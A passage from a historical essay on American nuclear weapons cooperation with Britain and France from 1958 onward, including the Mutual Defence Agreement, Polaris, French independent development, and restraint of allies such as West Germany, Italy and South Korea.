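Congress added the condition, although Eisenhower had wanted more freedom to cooperate with all the NATO allies. That June, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that the committee's version was satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Legislators worried that sharing would create new nuclear powers, so they limited help to countries that already had the bomb. Only Britain qualified, since France had not yet tested a weapon. Allies that had accepted American policy and not pursued nuclear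 weapons were also ineligible, so the law rewarded the spread of nuclear weapons that the McMahon Act had been meant to prevent.

Congress kept some control by requiring the president to find that each exchange would not pose an unreasonable risk to American security. The two houses could also act together to block an agreement within 60 days, a period shortened to 30 days for that year.

### What the two countries exchange

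The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the new law, and it took effect on 4 August. It covers weapon design, defense plans, training, intelligence on enemy nuclear forces, delivery systems and military reactors. It also let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor with fuel for ten years. The reactor went into HMS Dreadnought, the first British nuclear-powered submarine.

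A 1959 amendment extended the agreement to nonnuclear weapon parts and fissile material. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium. In return it received 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons, and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much of which became submarine fuel. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the agreement does not allow either country to give the other a complete nuclear weapon.

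American and British weapon designers met in Washington in late August 1958. The Americans described nine of their weapons, and the British described seven of theirs. At a second meeting in September, the Americans called a recess after Cook described Britain's newest devices, apparently because they had not expected the British to know so much. Their interest in one design led Cook to change the Grapple program to test it. John Corner, Aldermaston's chief theorist, estimated that the exchanges saved British scientists two years.

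### Why the United States changed its policy

The timing suggests that Sputnik helped restore American cooperation. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the correspondence, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, visited Macmillan on 9 October, and Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower and Dulles the next day. He urged the two countries to pool their resources against the Soviet challenge.

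That same day a reactor at Windscale caught fire. Macmillan feared that the accident would give opponents in Congress an argument against cooperation, so he had spare copies of the official report destroyed and told the printers to break up the type.

Macmillan was in Washington two weeks later. The visit ended on 25 October with the *Declaration of Common Purpose by the President and the Prime Minister* (1957). In it, the two leaders called national self-sufficiency out of date, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act, according to Hansard (1957), the record of Parliament.

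Eisenhower made that promise two weeks before Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, so the test cannot have caused it. The three earlier Grapple tests could have contributed, though they were hardly impressive. Eisenhower had wanted to reopen cooperation before Sputnik, partly because he had long considered the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was personally ashamed of it. But he had been president for almost five years without managing it, because Congress was the obstacle. Sputnik made legislators more willing to help an ally, and concerns about British security seemed less important once the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead.

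The repair of relations after Suez also helped, mainly by removing an obstacle. Britain and France had attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956, and American pressure had forced them to stop. Macmillan and Eisenhower met in Bermuda the following March and agreed to put the quarrel aside. According to Time, Eisenhower did not want to talk about "spilled milk". Friendly relations could not have been enough on their own, since Britain had been on good terms with Washington for most of the previous decade without regaining access.

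Britain also had territory to offer, which may have been its best bargaining asset since it gave up its uranium in 1948. At Bermuda, Eisenhower raised the possibility of basing American missiles in Britain. The Thor missile could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from the United States. Sputnik made basing much more urgent, because the administration was under pressure to respond quickly and did not yet have long-range missiles ready to deploy. The two governments settled most of the terms for Thor in December 1957, while also discussing nuclear information.

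### Whether the British bomb bought access

The wording of the 1958 law is the best evidence that Britain's weapons program helped it regain American cooperation. Eisenhower's goodwill, the bases and Sputnik could all have led Congress to share more with Britain, but the law allowed weapon designs to go only to a country with a substantial weapons program, which Congress knew Britain had. If Britain had abandoned its program in 1949, Congress might have written a different law, but it was worried enough about proliferation that it probably still would not have let Britain receive designs.

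At the meetings that August and September, the Americans at first intended to share only designs similar to those Britain already had, and they did not expect this to include thermonuclear weapons in the near future. They ended up disclosing much more. Macmillan wrote that they were "amazed to learn how much we already know", and he thought this was a major factor in persuading them to trust Britain with more than they had planned. He was congratulating his own scientists, so he had reason to give them the credit, but the US Atomic Energy Commission also told Congress that some British advances would benefit the United States.

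The chief evidence against the claim is that Britain's first bomb won so little American cooperation. Five years after Monte Bello, Britain could get the dimensions of American bombs but not their designs, and the 1954 act would have allowed it to have the dimensions even without a weapons program. The turning point came within three weeks of Sputnik. Congress seems very unlikely to have acted in 1958 without that shock, however well the Grapple tests had gone.

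Sputnik and the need for bases explain why the policy changed when it did, and the British weapons program explains why Britain got designs while other allies did not. The hydrogen bomb increased what Britain received, but Britain may not have needed one to qualify, because the law required progress in "atomic weapons" and Britain had been making those since 1952.

Building a hydrogen bomb was an expensive and unreliable way for Britain to regain access to American nuclear technology. Britain waited 12 years after the McMahon Act and regained access partly because of a Soviet rocket launch, which British ministers could not have planned for.

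### An American warhead and a canceled missile

Britain quickly used its new access to save money. It adapted the American Mark 28 hydrogen bomb and called the British version Red Snow. A bomb with this warhead cost about £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier version with a large British fission warhead. The American design was also lighter and used much less fissile material. Despite Britain's own work at Christmas Island, the bomb that the UK government calls the country's first operational thermonuclear weapon, Yellow Sun Mark 2, carried Red Snow. It entered service in 1961.

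The purchase was sensible because Britain lacked the resources to develop a full range of weapons, and its ministers had never wanted to duplicate American work for its own sake. But the savings made independent alternatives harder to justify, and Britain soon had few left.

The British government canceled its Blue Streak ballistic missile in 1960, mainly because a Soviet first strike could have destroyed the missiles in their silos. The next year it stopped further development of Blue Steel, a British air-launched missile, and joined the American Skybolt program instead. Skybolt would have let the V-bombers attack from beyond the reach of Soviet air defenses.

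President John Kennedy's administration canceled Skybolt in 1962. The missile's rising cost and delays are probably enough to explain the decision, since the administration also gave it up for its own air force. Still, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's dislike of independent European nuclear forces made it easy to suspect a political motive. The motive made little difference to Britain, which had an aging bomber force, no replacement under development, and no say in whether the Americans finished the missile.

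Macmillan and Kennedy met soon afterward at Nassau in the Bahamas, where Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963. Britain would pay for the missiles plus 5 percent toward research and development, and would build its own submarines and warheads. It would assign the force to NATO, except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

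Polaris entered service in 1968 on the first of four British submarines. It was a better weapon than Skybolt and much cheaper than a British equivalent would have been. Macmillan got it without a competing missile program to bargain with, since Britain had just canceled its own. This counts against the idea that an ally must keep a rival program running to keep its access. Britain still had its own warheads, though, and bases the Americans wanted. McNamara also thought it was better to help the British and have some control over what they did than to leave them alone.

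### How independent the British force was

The disagreement is partly about what "independent" means. The UK Ministry of Defence says the Mutual Defence Agreement saves Britain a great deal of money while keeping its deterrent "operationally independent", meaning that Britain can decide for itself to use the weapons. Holmes argues that the agreement completely ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent, but he is more concerned with who supplies the technology. The two positions are compatible, because a British prime minister could order an attack without asking Washington and still need American help to keep the missiles working.

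The Murphy-Dean Agreement of June 1958 set out how the British and American governments would consult before using American nuclear forces in Britain or British forces armed with American warheads (Jones 2024, *A matter of joint decision*). This was progress for Britain, because Truman had refused to put anything in writing when Attlee asked in 1950. But it also meant that British crews carrying American bombs were not a fully independent force.

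The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, says American officials correctly believed the British wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union if the United States did not come to their aid. Polaris addressed this old worry about American protection better than American bombs on British aircraft had, because Britain controlled the missiles and their warheads once they were at sea.

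Over the longer term, Britain was more vulnerable to an American cutoff. *Stalking Horses*, a history of Britain's civil nuclear program, measures dependence by how easily a country can find a substitute when its partner withholds something. By this measure Britain was less independent in 1963 than in 1957. It could have continued to make warheads, but replacing Polaris would have taken years. Britain also depended on the United States for nuclear testing. From 1962 it tested its weapons underground in Nevada, and when President George H. W. Bush stopped American testing in 1992, the British tests there stopped as well.

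Successive governments nevertheless renewed the arrangement. In the 1980s Britain chose Trident, another American missile, to replace Polaris, and again built the submarines itself. It spent most of its money for developing and producing the Trident warhead in the United States.

### The 2024 amendment

The Mutual Defence Agreement is still in force. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes it as the United States' most comprehensive agreement of its kind and reports ten amendments since 1958.

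The two governments signed the latest amendment on 25 July 2024, and it took effect that November. Until then, the provisions on transfers of materials and equipment had needed periodic renewal, most recently every ten years. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) deletes their expiry date, 31 December 2024, so the entire agreement now continues indefinitely. It also makes cooperation on naval reactors reciprocal, so Britain can supply technology as well as receive it. The change would go through without a vote unless either house of Parliament objected by 23 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

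The amendment gives Britain more security than it had under Roosevelt's private promises, but it does not guarantee access. The country that owns weapons information still decides, after consulting the other, whether sharing it is necessary. Neither may pass what it receives to a third country without permission, which limits Britain's freedom to work with other allies. If the two governments disagree about what the agreement requires, they have to settle it between themselves, and Britain cannot appeal to a court or arbitrator.

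## 1954 to 1996: France builds nuclear forces without American help

France had some of the world's leading nuclear scientists before the war. In May 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and three colleagues secretly registered three patents, including one on the chain reaction in uranium and one on explosives. In 1945, a year before the McMahon Act, General Charles de Gaulle's provisional government created an atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). According to *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008), developing weapons was one of the CEA's purposes from the beginning, although the military work really started only in the early 1950s. Billaud joined the weapons office in 1954 and later coordinated France's first nuclear test, so much of the paper is an insider's account.

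The McMahon Act applied to France as it did to Britain, but France had not been a party to the Quebec Agreement or a partner in the American project, so its program started without American help and never had to adjust to losing it.

### A program older than de Gaulle's presidency

In late December 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France met ministers and officials to discuss whether France should build a bomb. The participants later disagreed about how much he had decided, and his government fell a few weeks afterward. But in 1954 France's atomic energy commission (CEA) set up a secret weapons office with five employees, called the Office of General Studies. In May 1955 the defense minister and the minister in charge of the CEA signed an agreement making the CEA responsible for developing nuclear weapons. Within a few years the office's successor employed about 600 people.

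Officials kept the work going while governments came and went. France was fighting colonial wars in Indochina and then Algeria, many politicians did not want an expensive long-term program, and most scientists opposed a French bomb. The CEA answered directly to the prime minister and had unusual freedom. *Political Designs*, a study of French reactors and national policy, says the CEA's leaders alone ran the nuclear program through the early 1950s. Alain Peyrefitte, later the minister responsible for atomic energy, concluded that France had decided to build the bomb "under administrative hypnosis".

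France also had its own uranium. Nonproarchive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program*, an overview from March 1964, attributes the turn toward weapons in 1954 to the discovery of large deposits. By 1962 France was producing 1,600 tons of uranium metal a year. Domestic uranium made the program possible and meant that nobody could stop it by withholding ore, but it doesn't explain why France wanted a bomb.

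American pressure during the Suez crisis of 1956 gave French politicians a stronger reason to want a bomb, especially since the Soviet Union was threatening France and Britain with rockets. Prime Minister Guy Mollet had come to office skeptical of a French bomb, but after Suez he let the military work expand. Many in Paris concluded that France could not rely on American protection when the two countries' interests differed.

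Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the CEA, drew the opposite lesson from Suez. In a top-secret note in July 1959, he warned de Gaulle that atomic weapons would not help France resist outside pressure, citing Britain, which had the bomb in 1956 and still gave in. He wrote that a few bombs would create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence" (quoted in Pelopidas and Philippe, *Unfit for purpose*).

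By then the program was nearly ready for a test. The government had signed a contract for a prototype bomber, the Mirage IV, in April 1957. On 11 April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard officially ordered a nuclear test. De Gaulle inherited the program when he returned to power that June, and he made the test a priority. France exploded its first device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, with a yield of 65 kilotons, about four times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

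### A small force to bring in a larger one

French leaders said in private that their force was too weak to deter the Soviet Union by itself. In May 1962 Hervé Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote that the force was mostly meant to trigger the use of American nuclear weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle told Peyrefitte the next year that the alliance did not oblige the United States to join a war right away, so France needed a force that could pull the Americans in, which he called "the starter."

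This is good evidence that distrust of American protection mattered at least as much as the denial of American technology. De Gaulle had the same doubt that Attlee had in 1947, and American bomb designs would not have removed it. Pelopidas and Philippe are skeptical of any single strategic explanation, because France chose much of the equipment before anyone worked out a strategy for it. In November 1961, after the government had ordered 50 Mirage IVs, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff complained that none of the service chiefs had properly studied which weapons the force needed.

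The French air force originally planned for a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 Soviet cities. A 1959 staff note calculated that about 40 bombers would be enough if France took two of the cities, but that it would need at least 316 to get through Soviet air defenses alone. France built 40 bombs and put 36 aircraft in its front-line squadrons, about the size of force planned for the joint attack.

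The aircraft were also smaller than planned. The air force wanted a long-range version of the Mirage IV, but the defense minister canceled it in August 1959 because of the cost, the technical risk and the difficulty of getting the American engines it might have needed. The smaller version needed to refuel in the air, so France asked to buy tankers from the United States, which agreed to sell 12 Boeing KC-135s. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, refueling added only about 300 miles to the bomber's range. On the route to Moscow, it would still have had 1,350 miles to fly after refueling, with fuel for 860 at most.

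The first Mirage IVs went on alert in 1964. Their bombs yielded about 50 kilotons on average and could have killed perhaps 40,000 to 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. De Gaulle had said France needed to be able to kill as many Russians as there were French people, about 48 million.

General Pierre Gallois, the force's best-known theorist, reasonably argued that an enemy needed only some doubt about whether France could strike back to be deterred. But that requires some weapons to survive a first attack, and British intelligence thought in 1972 that the bombers' chances were very poor. Even Gallois privately told an American intelligence source in 1963 that the Mirage IV force was already obsolete.

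Better weapons needed highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium. France had briefly hoped to share nuclear work with Italy and West Germany, but it built its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley. The plant, one of the most expensive parts of the program, began producing weapons-grade uranium in 1967. De Gaulle's advisers had failed to explain several things to him properly, including why the weapons program needed enriched uranium.

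In 1971, France added land-based missiles on the Plateau d'Albion in the southeast, and in 1972 it put its first missile submarine into service. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, the French force became credible and independent in 1974 at the earliest, when a third submarine made it possible to keep one at sea continuously.

### De Gaulle turns down Polaris

After Kennedy agreed at Nassau to sell Polaris missiles to Britain, he offered them to France on similar terms. De Gaulle refused at a press conference in January 1963. He pointed out that France had neither submarines to launch the missiles nor warheads for them. He also objected in principle to placing the French deterrent in a joint force under American command.

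The first objection was fair. France had no equivalent of the Mutual Defence Agreement to help it with warheads and was years away from a hydrogen bomb, so the same offer was worth much less to France than to Britain.

But de Gaulle would probably have refused even a better offer. The United States would accept a new allied nuclear force only if the ally assigned it to NATO, aimed it according to NATO plans, and reserved it for the alliance's defense except when "supreme national interests were at stake". Macmillan had accepted terms with this kind of exception, but de Gaulle wanted France to control its force at all times. In May 1962 he had said that the force was directed at "abusive protectors" as well as adversaries.

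Robert Galley, the French defense minister, told American officials a decade later that France could have bought missiles from the United States, as the British did, or continued to "play the card of independence" and make everything itself, according to the meeting record attached to Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1973). France chose independence, and its first missile submarine entered service four years after Britain's first Polaris submarine, a fairly short delay for a country that also had to develop the missile.

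An offer of access may therefore fail to end a rival program if its conditions deny the ally the control it wanted.

### What Washington refused and supplied

American policy toward France was restrictive, but it was never a complete embargo.

| Date | Item | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| From 1946 | Nuclear weapon designs | Refused |
| 1958 to 1959 | Inertial guidance system | Refused |
| 1959 | Submarine propulsion | Refused help with the reactor, but agreed to sell enriched uranium for one on land |
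| 1961 | Information for training French forces and planning with NATO | Supplied until 1966 |
| 1962 | 12 KC-135 tankers | Agreed to sell |
| 1963 | Polaris missiles | Offered with conditions, which de Gaulle rejected |
| 1964 | Other significant help for a French strategic force | Barred under NSAM 294 |
| 1965 | Large computer for nuclear weapons work | Refused |

The main statement of the policy was the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (NSAM 294) of 20 April 1964. It directed officials to prevent any assistance that was reasonably likely to help France develop nuclear warheads or strategic delivery systems by significantly affecting "timing, quality or costs". It also barred help that would identify the United States as a major supplier. The ban covered government exchanges, equipment sales, joint research and dealings between private companies, including those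 that went through third parties.

NSAM 294 didn't change policy very much. The previous August, Kennedy had said that American help would depend on France bringing its nuclear policy into line with the McMahon Act and integrating its forces into NATO, according to Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), seminar slides from the French computing research institute. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also thought that the memorandum merely clarified existing practice. In late 1964, he wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that officials should take as much care to avoid refusing France things that made no significant difference to its strategic force as to withhold things that did.

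Rusk's example was a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under the 1959 agreement. He wanted the request approved quickly. He wrote that a refusal would cause France only a "minor technical inconvenience" but would look like a broken promise.

Some exceptions were harder to explain. According to a document in The Black Vault's *Agenda for luncheon meeting, May 5, 1964* (1964), officials decided around May 1964, within weeks of the memorandum, to continue the sale of a Pratt & Whitney jet engine even though it would improve French nuclear capability. The guidance units in the missiles on the Plateau d'Albion also relied on American patents and know-how, although the United States had earlier refused to supply a complete guidance system. The United States had so many commercial and military ties with France that no single order could block every route by which technology reached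 the French program.

American officials had several reasons for the policy. Bruno Tertrais, in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, says that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations feared a new nuclear power might draw the United States into a nuclear war. The fear was reasonable, since some French leaders privately hoped to do that. American officials also worried that Germany might want nuclear weapons too, according to an AFP report carried by Space Daily.

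### The computer refusal and the Plan Calcul

In 1964 the American company Control Data introduced the 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. The CEA wanted one for its weapons work. Washington denied the export license in May 1965, according to Inria's timeline, though accounts often date the refusal to 1966. The American and French finance ministers, Henry Fowler and Michel Debré, later exchanged letters confirming that France could not have advanced American computers for designing nuclear weapons.

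The refusal applied to France's weapons designers, while French companies and civilian laboratories could still buy the same computers. In 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other European country, including seven Control Data machines from the 6000 series.

It still embarrassed the government and helped supporters of a national computer industry. The government also had an industrial reason to act, because General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul to give France its own computer industry. It created a state office to direct the work and backed a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII).

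The program aimed at a different market from the one the refusal had affected. CII's main task was to produce mid-range business computers, and Inria's slides describe the plans for a large scientific machine, the P4, as "very vague". The government had hoped to avoid running the program like an arms program, in which the state paid for, directed and bought everything. According to *Plan Calcul*, a 2022 article in the *Business History Review*, the state ended up as funder, entrepreneur and client anyway.

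CII built and sold computers, but it started with a large machine licensed from an American company. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in Unidata, a European venture. Two years later the French government abandoned Unidata and chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, whose main owner was American. The Plan Calcul trained engineers and kept some manufacturing in France, but it did not end French dependence on American computers.

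The clearest evidence of this is that the weapons designers ordered another Control Data machine, the 7600, in the mid-1970s, almost a decade after the start of the Plan Calcul, and again needed an American license. American officials disagreed about whether to grant it. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that IBM was also protesting, because the government had told the company for years that such sales were forbidden.

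The 1976 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended an exception to NSAM 294 for the computer. Kissinger wrote that a refusal would not stop France from developing its forces, though it might slow the process somewhat. By then he also saw the computer as a way to get French cooperation on nuclear exports.

### The hydrogen bomb

The US refusal to supply a faster computer seems to have had little effect on the French hydrogen bomb. The CEA's design center at Limeil, near Paris, already had an IBM Stretch, a very powerful American computer. In June 1965 the head of its fusion group demanded all the available computing power to write a new program, and the dispute split the department. Billaud, who ran the center, thought the physicists were missing an idea that more calculation would not supply. A faster computer might have prevented the dispute, but it probably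 would not have produced the bomb sooner.

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. Britain had taken about five years from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb that worked as intended, and China had taken less than three. China had no American help either, so being denied American designs cannot explain why France took so much longer than China.

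Billaud and Journé mainly blame the French Defense Ministry, which refused to fund the research. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the armed forces didn't want nuclear laboratories to take money from conventional weapons. When planning began for the submarine force, the military asked for large fission warheads. De Gaulle confirmed that choice in May 1963.

De Gaulle changed his mind when he realized that China might get a hydrogen bomb first. In January 1966 he told Peyrefitte to have one ready for testing by 1968 and asked, "Are we going to let the Chinese get ahead of us?" Prime Minister Georges Pompidou was less concerned. That September he told Peyrefitte that it would be too bad if France had not reached that level by 1970, and added, "What does it matter anyway?"

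De Gaulle's impatience did not help at first. After visiting Limeil, he wondered whether the government could hire more capable people. The CEA removed Billaud as director in March 1966. A young engineer, Michel Carayol, rediscovered the missing idea in April 1967, 16 years after the Americans, but his superiors did little with it until a meeting in September. A tip from a foreign source then helped speed up the test.

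Billaud had an obvious reason to blame the ministry and the managers who dismissed him, but de Gaulle partly supported his account. After the visit to Limeil, de Gaulle admitted that no one could have expected the scientists to be more determined than the authorities, who had evaded the question.

### Secret help from Nixon

American policy changed after Richard Nixon became president and de Gaulle resigned in 1969. The public knew little about it until 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. Based on interviews with former officials, Ullman dated the secret program to 1973, but declassified papers have since shown that it began earlier. According to a National Security Archive announcement reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011), the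 French made the first request in December 1969. Nixon and Pompidou, then president of France, tacitly agreed in February 1970 that some cooperation was possible.

The help was modest at first. In 1971 Nixon approved assistance with nuclear safety and with making existing French missiles more reliable, but not with developing new ones. According to a US State Department record of August 1973, American experts had, among other things, helped the French bond solid fuel to its missile casing and fix corroding gas tanks. They had also helped with gyroscopes that could drift and force a submarine to surface to check its position by the stars.

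The French also wanted help with warheads, which was legally much more difficult. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, explained to Galley how they might get around the problem. French designers would describe what they were doing, and the Americans would criticize it and say, "That's the wrong way." Officials called this *negative guidance*. In theory, the Americans would not hand over any of their own designs.

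The distinction was slight. At a meeting the next month, Galley said that France's highest priority was to choose among three approaches to the fission trigger of a warhead. If an American expert ruled out two of them, the French would know which one to build. Galley was willing to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in exchange for such advice, which he thought would save France from spending time and money on false starts.

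It is uncertain when negative guidance on warheads began. A White House paper of September 1973 said that officials had agreed to provide it in mid-October, but the Defense Department was reluctant to proceed without a formal presidential decision. More than two years later, an American official told a French representative that help with trigger design was still not authorized because of the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975). Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president of France in 1974, later confirmed the practice in his memoirs. The files may never show the date, since Galley had promised that there would be "no written trace" of the assistance.

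Ullman thought the cooperation had almost certainly broken American law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House confirmed in May 1989 that it had shared some nuclear weapons information with France since 1972 but said this was legal. Ullman acknowledged that most exchanges with France had avoided weapon design, whereas the United States and Britain routinely exchanged designs.

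Nixon told Pompidou in June 1973 that he wanted nothing political in return for his offer. But another US State Department record quotes Kissinger privately calling the discussions "a totally cynical exercise" that would help break up European unity. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973), he wanted to show Galley enough to make him "drool" without giving much away. He also wanted to help because he worried that France might elect a neutralist government if its nuclear program failed.

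The United States had mixed results when it tried to use this help as leverage. In early 1974, after a dispute over energy policy, the Pentagon planned to hold off on new initiatives and slow existing ones. An official noted that French leaders did not consider the nuclear safety program particularly valuable anyway, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. The next year, President Gerald Ford approved broader help with missiles but excluded technology for sending one missile's warheads to separate targets.

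In 1985 the two governments amended their 1961 agreement to allow more exchanges on nuclear weapons, which also gave the cooperation a firmer legal basis. They updated it in 1996, when both were adapting to a ban on nuclear testing. Tertrais says the nuclear exchanges had become much more reciprocal by then.

### France and Britain compared

France reached most stages later than Britain, and the gap was largest for hydrogen bombs.

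| Stage | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | 1952 | 1960 |
| Atomic bombs operational on new strategic bombers | 1956 | 1964 |
| First hydrogen bomb test to work as intended | 1957 | 1968 |
| First hydrogen bombs in service | 1961 | 1976 |
| First missile submarine in service | 1968 | 1972 |

Much of the gap reflects France's later start. France tested its first bomb a little over five years after creating its weapons office. Britain took about as long from formal decision to test, even though its designers had worked at Los Alamos during the war. The 15-year gap in operational hydrogen bombs has more to do with access, because Britain could use an American design while France had to finish its own after years of neglecting the research.

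France also paid for more of the work itself. It developed its own missiles and warheads and pursued air, land and sea forces at the same time, which Billaud and Journé say may now look like a waste of resources. Britain avoided much of this expense by buying from the United States.

Building a bomb did not give France the access that Britain had. In 1959 the CIA considered whether a sophisticated French test might meet the legal conditions for an exchange, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The CIA Declassified Reports on The French Nuclear Weapons Program (1959)*. After 1960 France had a good case that it had made the "substantial progress" the 1958 law required. But the law allowed a president to share designs without requiring it, and Kennedy and Johnson did not want to. De Gaulle further weakened France's case in 1966 by withdrawing French forces from NATO's military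 command. Tertrais thinks Nixon changed the policy because the United States could no longer stop the French program and might as well gain some influence over it. On that view, the bomb eventually gave France some access, but a decade after the first test and on much narrower terms than Britain's.

Building its own forces was slow and expensive, but it gave France more autonomy. Tertrais judges that France remained more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. In the 1960s, the claim of independence was mostly rhetoric. As Pelopidas and Philippe point out, the early force depended on American tankers and foreign know-how, and French planners learned the exact locations of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles only in 1974, from American intelligence. Later, France could make and replace its own submarines, missiles and warheads. An American cutoff would then have made improvements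 slower and more expensive, but France would still have had missiles, whereas Britain would eventually have had none.

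## 1957 to 1988: allies that considered nuclear weapons and did not build them

Most American allies that considered nuclear weapons never built them, so judging allies by Britain and France alone would introduce selection bias. About 30 countries have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts more than half of them as American partners.

After 1958 Washington still withheld bomb designs from every ally except Britain. It had done little to make France end its nuclear weapons program, but it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up theirs.

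### West Germany and Italy

In 1954, as a condition of joining NATO, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. The promise did not rule out making them elsewhere.

Lanoszka traces West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons to the prospect of American troop withdrawals. Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive ground forces, and American newspapers reported plans for large withdrawals from Europe. Shortly afterward, West Germany joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons.

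The Italian government was more concerned with its rank in NATO. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, quotes the diplomat Massimo Magistrati, who concluded in 1953 that only countries with access to nuclear weapons would make the alliance's crucial decisions. But Italy was badly placed to build a bomb. Its leading physicist, Edoardo Amaldi, had dropped nuclear research in 1941 for fear of being asked to work on weapons, and he remained opposed to military work. In 1952 the army let an amateur named Ubaldo Loschi try to set off a thermonuclear explosion with electromagnetic waves on a beach near Rome, but the attempt failed. Nuti thinks Italy joined the three-country project mainly to press Washington to share more.

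De Gaulle ended France's joint nuclear work with Italy and West Germany when he returned to power in 1958. In a memorandum for its minister, Italy's Ministry of Defense (1960) was still compiling progress reports on weapons that the three countries would own together, but they had no realistic way to make them without France. The project ended because France, which had the most advanced program, preferred to have its own bomb, not because of American pressure. Any ally that tries to build with others runs the risk that the most advanced partner will leave to build alone.

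Washington refused to give West Germany or Italy their own warheads and offered shared arrangements instead. West Germany got hundreds of thousands of American troops, a treaty guarantee and American nuclear weapons on its territory. The United States kept custody of the warheads, but according to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, West German troops had physical access to them. Italy hosted an American unit equipped with tactical nuclear weapons and later hosted 30 Jupiter missiles. It bargained hard, and the United States paid much of the cost of the Jupiters. Nuti says Italy did not achieve its ultimate goal of equal status with the other Western Europeans.

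The most ambitious offer was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of ships carrying Polaris missiles. Crews from several countries would have served together on each ship, and the United States would have kept a veto over firing. West Germany would have helped run a nuclear force without being able to use it alone. The Johnson administration dropped the idea, and Miller says the decision seems to have led West Germany to consider nuclear weapons again. NATO later set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a voice in discussions of how the alliance would use its nuclear weapons.

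Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept *safeguards*, which are inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian material to bombs. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, cite considerable evidence that both superpowers wanted the treaty largely to keep West Germany nonnuclear. Italy and West Germany resisted it together behind the scenes, and the Italians also sounded out Japan and India. The two European countries signed in 1969 but did not ratify the treaty until 1975. By then West Germany had the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, so it kept much of the ability to make a bomb even though it had renounced the weapon.

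The United States had little need to threaten Italy, but it did threaten West Germany, most seriously in the early 1960s, when Bonn was drawing closer to de Gaulle and American officials suggested that the United States might leave Europe. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from this case that a protector may need such threats to keep an ally from getting the bomb. Lanoszka doubts this, because he finds that Washington had trouble turning its economic power into German concessions and that domestic politics better explains why Bonn accepted the NPT. Bonn signed within weeks of Willy Brandt's Social Democrats taking over the government, which supports the domestic explanation. But the change of government doesn't explain why earlier governments, which were less friendly to the treaty, had not built a bomb either.

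### South Korea and the French reprocessing plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration announced a large troop withdrawal from South Korea after barely consulting its government. The withdrawal was part of a new policy of expecting Asian allies to do more for their own defense. According to Lanoszka, South Korea responded by exploring nuclear weapons and then beginning a secret program.

The program needed plutonium, so South Korea arranged to buy a plant from France that would have let it extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. France could sell such a reprocessing plant because it had spent the previous two decades building its own nuclear industry. South Korea could therefore get around an American refusal by buying from France, another ally that the United States had once refused to help.

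American officials discovered the weapons program and campaigned against it from 1974 to 1976. They wanted South Korea to cancel the French plant and ratify the NPT, and it did both. They threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and warned that the wider relationship, including security, was at risk. If it complied, South Korea could keep the alliance, the American nuclear weapons on its territory and access to civilian reactors.

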